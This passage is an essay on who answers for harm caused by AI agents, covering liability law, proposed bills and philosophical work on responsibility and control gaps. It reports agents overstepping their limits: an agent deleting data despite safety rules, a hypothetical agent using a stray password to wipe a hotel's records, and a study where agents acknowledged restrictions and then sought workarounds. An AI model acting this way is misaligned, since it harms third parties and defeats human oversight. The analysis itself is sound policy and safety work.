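In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule is section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which was added by AB 316. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the signing of her bill that October.

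The statute removes little more than one argument from the defendant's case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. Late amendments, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) dates to September 2, clarified that defendants can still raise any other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can point to the fault of any other person or entity.

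Plaintiffs still have to establish every element of their claim, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *AB 316* (2025). The committee also knew of no defendant who had won with the argument the bill forbids. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make anyone's case easier to prove.

On premise 2, the statute bars defendants from arguing that they lacked control but still lets them argue that they lacked knowledge. A travel firm sued in California could not defend itself by saying that its agent deleted the records on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do this. Much of the same evidence would support both arguments, so judges will have to decide when evidence that an agent was unpredictable amounts to the barred defense and when it is allowed because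 it bears on foreseeability.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), put the view more bluntly at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). According to Brinsa, Ferguson also claimed that when companies had described a system as slipping out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

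This is wrong as a description of every incident, because the PocketOS agent broke its instructions. Ferguson's argument would be stronger if it were about access instead of orders, since PocketOS had left everything needed to do the damage within the agent's reach.

His record also suggests a narrower position than the remarks do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that a provider is not liable merely because customers could misuse its product, unless it knows or has reason to know that they will. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. Brinsa concludes that what matters to Ferguson is direction, knowledge, control and conduct, and adds that no statute or court ruling yet supports the Austin remarks.

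The FTC is now asking the companies what they knew. On September 30 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The investigation had begun in the summer, and by mid-October the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each 50-page demand covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and its spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

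This already looks like accountability in Bovens's sense, because officials can question the companies and the companies may face consequences. Anthropic has said that the investigation could result in significant costs and changes to the design of its models. But the FTC's power here covers only unfair or deceptive practices. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show a substantial injury that people could not avoid, as Ferguson himself argued in the Rytr case.

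Criminal law is a worse fit. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws are poorly equipped for autonomous agents because the main statute applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. Tracing a break-in to someone's earlier carelessness does not establish that anyone intended the access.

### Where tracing goes wrong

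One objection is that the person who made the earlier choice may not have foreseen the harm. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, imagines Jeff, who at 15 sets out to become more like the popular jerks at his school. He succeeds, and years later, as a manager, he lays people off with casual cruelty. If Jeff can no longer help being a jerk, his responsibility for the cruelty has to come from his choice at 15, when he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that it was enough that he could have expected a jerk to treat people badly, even if he could not have foreseen the layoffs in particular.

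As with John and the treadmill, whether tracing succeeds then depends on how broadly one describes the harm. It nearly always fails on the narrowest description and nearly always succeeds on the broadest. A sensible middle course is to require a description specific enough to suggest a precaution. The travel firm could respond to "agents may use credentials they come across and delete data" by clearing out its passwords and restricting deletions, whereas the only precaution suggested by "agents may do harm" is not to use agents.

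Another objection to tracing is that it may lead back to everyone. In the travel firm's case, it could reach the developer, the developer's investors, the companies that sold it chips, and the hotel employee who sent the password. Most of these people drop out because they had no reason to expect trouble, or because their choices barely changed its probability. The rest can share the blame, and courts routinely divide damages by degree of fault. This reply is less convincing when a dozen firms each add a little risk and each act reasonably, because tracing depends on finding at least one bad choice and none of them may have made one.

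People looking for someone to blame often stop too early, at the nearest human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that operator to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who stalled the plane, although years of automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

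In a later example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while driving itself. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but she had far less power over the car than the people who designed the test.

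A defender of tracing can fairly say that these are examples of tracing done badly. Done properly, it leads to whoever had the most power to prevent the harm and the most reason to use it. But the evidence may lead investigators to someone else. Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized each task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. An investigator who reads only who authorized the task, or who takes Ferguson's remark about telling a tool what to do too literally, will trace the harm to the person who typed the request, who in the booking case is the customer. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* suggests better questions, such as why the agent had more privileges than its work required.

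### Who answers for the hotel's records

On this view, the travel firm is accountable for the deletion, not the person who asked for a room. The firm kept another company's password where its agent could read it, and it let the agent log in to outside systems and delete things there without anyone's approval. Since the PocketOS incident, a firm in its position has had reason to guard against this. The developer is also accountable if it knew from testing that the model uses passwords it comes across and did not warn its customers.

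The hotel would probably sue the travel firm for negligence. It has a good argument that the firm owed it a duty of care, since the firm held the hotel's password. Causation is simple because the agent could not have logged in without the password. The firm could argue that the hotel was careless to send the password and more careless not to keep a backup, which might reduce the amount the hotel recovers.

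But suppose the travel firm had cleared out every password and required approval for deletions, and the developer had tested the model thoroughly and reported what it found. The agent then gets into the hotel's system through a flaw nobody knew about and wipes the records anyway. The loss can be traced only to the choice to run an agent at all. A defender of the view can say that this choice is enough, because everybody knows that agents sometimes do surprising things. But then the travel firm has to answer for the loss however careful it was, and unless using an agent was itself wrong, it is hard to see what the firm is being blamed for. It would be answering for a risk it chose to run, and one can argue for that without claiming that the firm had control.

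## The view that liability should not depend on control

The careful travel firm did nothing wrong, but its agent wiped out a season of the hotel's bookings. On the view that liability should not depend on control, someone still owes the hotel money, and the hotel would not have to show that anyone could have prevented the loss. People who hold this view reject premise 1 of the argument from control as a claim about liability, though many of them would accept it as a claim about blame.

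### Liability without fault before AI

Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however good the cage was. With ordinary animals, liability usually depends on what the keeper knew. Under American common law, a dog's owner becomes strictly liable for its attacks once the owner knows, or has reason to know, that this particular dog is unusually dangerous. English law can be harsher. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened some horses at night, and they broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car and badly injured the driver. The courts found no fault with the fencing, but the House of Lords held the keepers liable, by three votes to two, because horses tend to bolt when terrified and the keepers knew this.

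An AI agent is more like these horses than like a tiger, because it usually does what people want but occasionally something triggers unwanted behavior. A developer that has seen its model use passwords it happened to find during testing is in much the same position as the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. Under a rule like the one for dogs, the developer would be liable even if it had improved its safeguards.

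American courts apply strict liability to blasting and to some other activities that are dangerous no matter how carefully people do them. The rule grew out of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which an English mill owner had to pay after water from his new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. Contractors had built the reservoir, and nobody showed that the mill owner himself had been careless.

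Employers pay for their employees' wrongs even when nobody ordered them. In 1963 a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some wheels on the wall of its dry dock. Water flooded in, and the ship slid off its blocks and damaged the dock. The Coast Guard gained nothing from his act, but in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) a federal appeals court made the government pay. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim accidents that are "characteristic of its activities", which here included damage done by sailors returning drunk.

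For defective products, the classic argument comes from *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a soda bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote in a separate opinion that manufacturers should pay for such injuries even without negligence, because they can insure against them and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. The court adopted strict product liability in 1963, and the European Community adopted a similar law in 1985.

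None of these rules makes people pay for every harm they cause. An employer, for example, pays only if the employee did something wrong, and a manufacturer pays only if the product had a defect. Anyone who wants to extend these rules to AI has to say what triggers liability as well as who pays.

### Why careful people should pay

The main reason for such rules is that whoever creates a danger for their own purposes should pay for the harm it causes. The legal scholar George Fletcher refined this idea in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), arguing that people owe compensation when they expose others to more risk than those others impose on them. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so it is fair that they pay only for carelessness. A blaster's neighbors pose no comparable risk in return, so the blaster owes them compensation even after taking care. The hotel is like one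 of those neighbors, since it had no agent at work in the travel firm's systems. This argument will weaken if agents become so common that every hotel has one.

Another ground for liability is profit. Suppose such an accident costs a hotel $100,000. At the earlier example's lower accident rate of 1 in 500,000 bookings, the expected cost is 20 cents a booking. If the travel firm has to pay for these accidents, its customers will pay about 20 cents more for a trip. If it doesn't, the firm and its customers share a saving of 20 cents, and occasionally a hotel that gained nothing from the arrangement loses $100,000.

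The same figures show why it matters who can insure. A firm with enough bookings, or an insurer with enough such firms, can estimate how many accidents to expect and set money aside, whereas a hotel can't tell whose agents will reach its systems. The ability to insure is a weak ground for liability by itself, because hotels can buy insurance too, and if this ability were enough, anyone rich could be held liable for anything. It only helps to choose among people who already have some connection with the harm.

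These grounds do not all support holding the same party liable. The developer gave the model its tendencies, but the travel firm exposed this hotel to it. The developer can probably absorb a bigger loss, while the travel firm knows more about what its agent can access. Most proposals for AI liability put the cost mainly on one of them.

### Strict liability for developers

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He argues the case at length in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two main faults in current American law: victims must prove negligence, and they can seldom get punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

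Negligence is a poor fit as long as nobody knows how to make a model reliable, because the developer may have taken every available precaution, and courts seldom ask whether it was reasonable to build the model at all.

Courts could in principle adopt Weil's rule without new legislation. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Driving does not qualify because it is in common usage. Using AI agents is quickly becoming common too, but only a few companies train frontier models, which helps explain why Weil concentrates on developers. A court might not count the hotel's loss of reservation records as physical harm.

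Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). He is probably right about judges, who tend to extend old doctrines slowly, but social usefulness is a weak reason to spare developers, since blasting is also useful and blasters are still strictly liable for the damage they cause.

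A statute would avoid these difficulties. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan published a draft bill for comment, which she called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The news release carried by Targeted News Service presents the bill as a way to hold developers accountable for harm by their agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It would apply even to developers that took reasonable care.

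The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has drafted a narrower model bill for American states. It would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harms, and victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Deployers and users would be exempt. According to the institute's summary, developers that release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would stay liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had built a new model from them. The bill would not cover the hotel's loss of a season's reservations, because that harm is not catastrophic.

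Holding only the developer liable can also be unfair. In the original booking case, the travel firm left another company's password where the agent could find it. If the developer pays all the damages, it also pays for the travel firm's mistake. Courts can already correct this by letting one defendant recover part of the money from another, but a law that exempts deployers outright would prevent that.

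### Liability for the firm that uses the agent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the problem that parts of criminal law, copyright and free speech law make liability depend on intent. AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, so a firm might escape liability by giving software a task that could make the firm liable if a human employee did it.

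They propose objective standards, which either compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done or presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts. They would hold the agent's principals liable, meaning the people who design, deploy and use it. They think nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with a machine. For the travel firm, this suggests comparing the agent's conduct with a clerk's, the same benchmark that Reed and colleagues propose for regulators.

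It is less clear whether a careful principal would be liable. Ayres and Balkin want the law to judge agents' conduct by an objective standard, but they also refer to principals' duty to take reasonable steps to reduce risks. If the standard applies to the agent's conduct, the travel firm is liable whenever its agent falls short of what is expected of a clerk. If it applies to the firm's precautions instead, a careful firm is not liable, and the proposal is a version of negligence.

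Vicarious liability would make the firm liable, because an employer's own care is no defense. But it requires someone else to have committed a wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person that could commit one. The UK taskforce rejected vicarious liability for this reason. A legislature could avoid the problem by making firms liable for anything their AI agents do that would be wrongful if an employee did it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead propose letting courts weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

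A rule that always holds the user of an agent liable can be harsh. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear the risk of errors they could not have foreseen, such as when someone hides malicious instructions in text that the agent reads. This objection is weaker for the travel firm than it would be for the customer who wanted a room, because the firm is a business that chose to sell the agent's services.

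### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Victims can recover little from a firm that cannot pay damages, so Weil's paper also proposes that legislatures require insurance for training and deploying advanced AI, and that part of any punitive damages go into an AI safety fund. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a later version in which the amount of insurance would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

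Britain already has a similar rule for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to find out whether the software or the owner was to blame.

Agents are harder to insure than cars. Car accidents mostly happen one at a time, but thousands of firms may run the same model, so a single flaw could damage records at many hotels in the same week. Past claims are also a poor guide to future losses when developers replace their models every few months.

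Compensation funds pay victims without requiring a defendant. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three responses to harm by AI agents: compensation funds, ordinary liability, and immunity from lawsuits for companies that accept measures such as outside audits. The United States has a compensation fund for vaccine injuries, which it finances with a tax on each dose. An AI equivalent could collect a small levy from developers or deployers.

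A compensation fund suits cases where a dozen firms each add a little risk, because nobody has to work out how much each contributed. But the hotel might be compensated without any forum questioning the travel firm or the developer about what they did, so in Bovens's terms there would be no accountability. If companies instead received immunity in exchange for audits, outsiders would learn more about how they behave, but the hotel would bear its own loss.

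### What European law now covers

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), entered into force in December 2024. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have to write it into national law by December 9, 2026. The law covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Earlier products generally remain under the 1985 rules.

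According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, a victim does not have to show fault, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Software now counts as a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* points to a recital under which AI developers count as manufacturers. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the maker of a defective component can also be liable for damage when another manufacturer builds it into a finished product. A model's developer could therefore have to pay for damage caused by somebody else's agent if the model was defective.

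Control still matters under the directive, but mainly in deciding how long a manufacturer remains liable. A toaster leaves its maker's control when it goes on sale, and the maker can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose later. A software company can keep updating what it has sold, and the directive counts that ability as control. It removes the defense if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers and can update it at any time may therefore stay liable for as long as people use it. This is a much looser idea of control than Matthias had in mind. Courts can also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, so the maker of Matthias's elevator could not escape liability just by showing that the system had learned on its own.

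One defense preserves part of the argument from control. Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was within their control. Product Law Perspective (2026) applies the exceptions for software and updates to this defense as well, but the directive applies them only to the defense that the defect arose after sale. The test is what the world's experts could have discovered, not what the company knew. Since the PocketOS incident, a developer could hardly claim that no one could have discovered that agents use stray credentials to delete data, but the defense might still succeed if the developer's model did something truly new.

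The hotel cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive also covers lost data only if the data was not used for professional purposes. If the booking agent had erased a guest's holiday photographs, the guest might have a claim, but a company with a ruined reservation system does not.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive might have helped the hotel prove its case, but it would not have made a careful firm pay.

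The hotel is in a similar position under English law. Strict product liability and vicarious liability are probably both unavailable, so the hotel would need a contract or a negligence claim. The UK taskforce's exception for unforeseeable kinds of act could defeat a claim against the careful travel firm.

### Lawsuits instead of rules in Washington

The Trump administration also prefers existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws will do more for safety than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On October 9, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy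 any harm, or face unspecified consequences (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

Bessent's sentence describes strict liability, but existing law mostly imposes a weaker form of liability. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for damage caused by rogue agents or how careful companies have to be. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If the administration wants creators to be liable for whatever they build, it will need new legislation.

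Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would expose developers and operators to both civil and criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). But Stanciuc writes that developers would be liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so the bill still depends on fault.

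The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would go further and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the bill in November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the outline as a set of federal safety requirements for frontier AI.

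This clause reverses the argument from control. A developer would normally argue in its defense that it never intended what the model did, but under the clause that lack of intent is part of what makes it liable. The hotel could claim because it is a third party, but PocketOS probably could not, because it chose the agent that deleted its data.

The word "unintended" could be hard to apply. If a user tells an agent to break into a hotel's system and it obeys, the user intended the act, and the developer would presumably not be liable under this clause. The outcome is less clear if the user tells the agent to get a room whatever it takes. Courts might also limit liability to foreseeable harms, as they usually do with strict liability, which would revive much of the old dispute about foresight. Most of the bill, which also covers testing and approval, would take effect only after 18 months.

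### The hotel's claim under two of the proposals

Under the SAFE AI Act's clause, the developer pays the hotel because nobody intended the deletion and it harmed a third party. This holds whether the travel firm left the password unsecured or took every precaution. The result seems right if the firm was careful, because any fault lay in the model. If the firm left the password unsecured, as in the original case, the clause is too lenient on the firm unless the developer can recover part of the money from it.

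If vicarious liability extended to AI agents, the travel firm would pay in both versions, because a clerk who did the same thing would have committed a wrong in the course of the job. As in the dry dock case, nobody ordered the damage, but the agent's work includes getting past obstacles to a booking, and this sort of accident is a risk of that work.

The careful travel firm would then want to recover its money from the developer, but its contract might not allow this. The model bill from the Future of Life Institute includes a finding that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability down to firms with little ability to test or safeguard the models. According to the institute's summary, its companion bill on product liability would void such terms and let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, in proportion to what each contributed.

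Under a rule like that, vicarious liability is the better of the two for the hotel, because the hotel can see whose agent logged in but may not know which company's model it was running on. MJ Rathbun's owner, for example, switched between models from several companies.

### Payment and blame

Strict liability can settle who pays for a harm, but compensation may not satisfy people who want to see someone punished. John Danaher calls this problem the "retribution gap" in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016). He argues that when someone causes serious harm, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. They will keep looking as robots cause more of the harm, but a robot is not a fit target for retribution, and its makers and users often won't deserve it either. Danaher worries that people will punish scapegoats or lose trust in a legal system that punishes nobody, although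 he notes that critics of retribution may see an opportunity to give it up.

The objection is correct about what liability can do, but it matters much less for a hotel's records than for a death. A business owner may be content with compensation and an explanation, while the parents of a child killed by a machine probably won't be. But if everyone was careful, punishing anyone would be unjust. In that case a retribution gap should be tolerated, and the greater danger is the one Elish described, that people will blame whichever human was nearest.

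Some philosophers think that people can fill the gap by taking responsibility for what they did not control. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing, such as a military commander, would agree in advance to answer for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. The managing director of the travel firm could accept her job on similar terms.

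Maximilian Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, rejects the part of this proposal that concerns blame and punishment. He thinks people can make themselves answerable for harm by an AI system, even after it has happened, through an act of communication, much as they can give permission by consenting. His view is more plausible, because a director who agrees to take the punishment for anything an agent does is no guiltier when the agent deletes the hotel's records. She can, however, commit to explaining what happened, apologizing and putting things right.

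Such an undertaking gives the hotel a person responsible for answering its questions, which a compensation fund would not. But it works only if someone is willing to give it, and the owner of MJ Rathbun stayed silent for six days and then wrote anonymously. Champagne and Tonkens link the undertaking to an office, which helps because a company or a regulator can make it a condition of the job. It then no longer depends on whether the director is willing to accept responsibility after the deletion.

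## The view that systems no one can control should not be used

If a director agrees in advance to answer for the booking agent, the hotel has someone to question, but the agent is no less likely to delete the hotel's records. Some people therefore want accountability to start earlier. They think a firm does wrong by switching on an agent it cannot keep from wrecking other people's records, even if the agent never wrecks any. Matthias considered giving up learning machines but rejected the option because he thought society could not do without them.

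### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because some harms are blameless accidents and designers, manufacturers, regulators or other people behind the machine are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable. Such a machine has what they call a "control gap", meaning that it has the power to affect people but lacks the sensitivity to moral reasons that it ought to have or at least imitate. The booking agent, for example, could log in and delete records, but it did not give enough weight to their value to the hotel.

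In a later paper, *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) add that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. The gap supposedly exists when blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

This argument works only against people who define the gap that way. The hotel can consistently say that its loss seemed to call for someone to answer for it and that, on inspection, nobody qualified. Veluwenkamp's own *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) splits the concept into two more precise ones.

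There is a case for worrying about control gaps even if the alleged contradiction is not real. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks return to the drunk driver, who exposes everyone on the road to an unacceptable risk whether or not he hits anybody. A sober driver may also kill someone, perhaps because the sun is in her eyes, but if she was not negligent, they count the accident as part of the accepted risk of driving. A control gap exists when a machine poses more risk than is acceptable for its kind. This limit may be stricter than for a person, because people forgive some human failings that they would not forgive in a design.

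The people who build, deploy and regulate a machine therefore have a duty to close its control gaps, and they can breach this duty before anything goes wrong. In the case of the careful travel firm, where tracing led only to the decision to run an agent, blame depends on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. If it was, the firm is blameless and only the question of payment is left. If the risk was too high, the firm is to blame for running the agent at all.

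Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat refusing to use a machine as a last resort, and they list four ways to close a gap. The first is to turn the machine into a genuine moral agent, which nobody can do on request for a booking agent. The travel firm could instead give a manager the knowledge and means to intervene, build technical barriers against deletions, or let the agent deal only with hotels that have agreed to it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject "fatalism", their name for the view that people should not deploy autonomous machines at all, which they attribute to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons because nobody could fairly be blamed for their war crimes. A general who accepted the blame in advance by signing Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" might satisfy him, but this would not close a control gap.

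### Designing for control

In engineers' version of this view, nobody should rely on an agent in risky settings without evidence that people can stop it. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, distinguish alignment, which makes good behavior more likely, from controllability, which is people's ability to halt, override, redirect or restrict an agent while it runs. An agent that usually behaves well may still fail to respond when people try to stop or redirect it.

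To measure the difference, they assembled 900 risky tasks in six categories, such as evading a company's rules or keeping unauthorized access to a system. Each task included a condition that should have stopped or limited the agent. OpenClaw agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went ahead anyway in 63% of the tasks. Publicly available safety add-ons reduced this to 58%, and a tool that manages which skills an agent uses reduced it to 59%. The rate was highest for tasks that involved scouting out a firm's internal systems, at 93% without safeguards and at least 90% with them. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the same goal.

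These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues generated the tasks with techniques for tricking models into misbehaving. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. The agents apparently received the restrictions as part of the written task, so the experiment mostly measured whether they obeyed instructions. Revoking a password would stop an agent from logging in with it even if the agent ignored its instructions.

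Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They want a separate software layer between the agent and the outside world that would check each action and could block it. The layer should put safety commands above the user's goals, stop the agent in time, enforce its limits during operation, keep them in force throughout a long task, and log what happens. They present this as a target for designers and did not test a complete version in their experiments.

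*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people should be able to reverse what an agent has done. It says developers should build shutdown mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with, deployers should decide when to use them, and whoever controls the agent's environment should undo the damage. In the booking case, this last duty might fall partly on the hotel's software supplier, which never chose to use an agent.

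The ability to stop an agent is most useful when the agent works for a long time. MJ Rathbun's owner had six days to stop the agent, whereas the PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, therefore want people to exercise much of their control before the agent starts. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's mail, dozens of items an hour. Each meeting it declines is declined for a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. If the research leader had to approve every action, she might as well answer the mail herself, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she sees the problem after the students have lost their meetings.

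Instead, she should write what Baum and colleagues call a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda. The travel firm's agenda might forbid the agent to delete anything that belongs to someone else, and require it to ask a clerk whenever a hotel's system returns an error. Either rule would have saved the hotel's records if the agent had followed it.

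The PocketOS agent had safety rules and broke them. Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless some mechanism makes the agent follow it. They also require the technology to preserve the reasons behind the rules, let people check the agent's record against them, and put corrections into effect promptly. If current technology cannot meet these conditions for a high-risk agent, they say deployment should wait until it can.

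If harm happens despite a good agenda, the person in charge still has to explain herself, even if she deserves no blame. The developer may owe a full explanation too. Baum and colleagues do not treat responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide between the two.

They concede that documented agendas and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. The person who signs the agenda could then become another of Elish's moral crumple zones. An engineering rule from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) helps here, "Assign responsibility only where control exists". So if someone's responsibility exceeds their control, the firm has to change one or the other. Jarmak also distinguishes advisory reviews, which can record a rejection without stopping the agent, from gates, which block it. If the travel firm makes a clerk responsible for the agent's deletions, it has to give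 her a gate that can block them.

However, the firm can comply with the rule by making nobody responsible for anything, which brings back the argument from control. People who want to keep uncontrolled systems out of use have to add that the firm may not reduce responsibility to match control when control is too low for the risk.

### Which rules are law

The European Union has written part of this view into law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires effective human oversight, including a stop button or something similar. This oversight must be proportionate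 to the risk, so Baum and colleagues leave open whether an agent that fails their conditions would also break the law.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The US Congress has several stronger proposals before it but had passed none of them as of early December 2026.

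Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on independent organizations to verify safety. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Schiff gave some of his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he warned that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies.

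The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act goes further on testing. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a given level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. If systems no one can control should not be used, limiting capability gains makes sense, because evidence that people can control one model may not hold for a much more capable successor. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, well before most of the bill.

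Two other proposals deal with models that are already running or close to release. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

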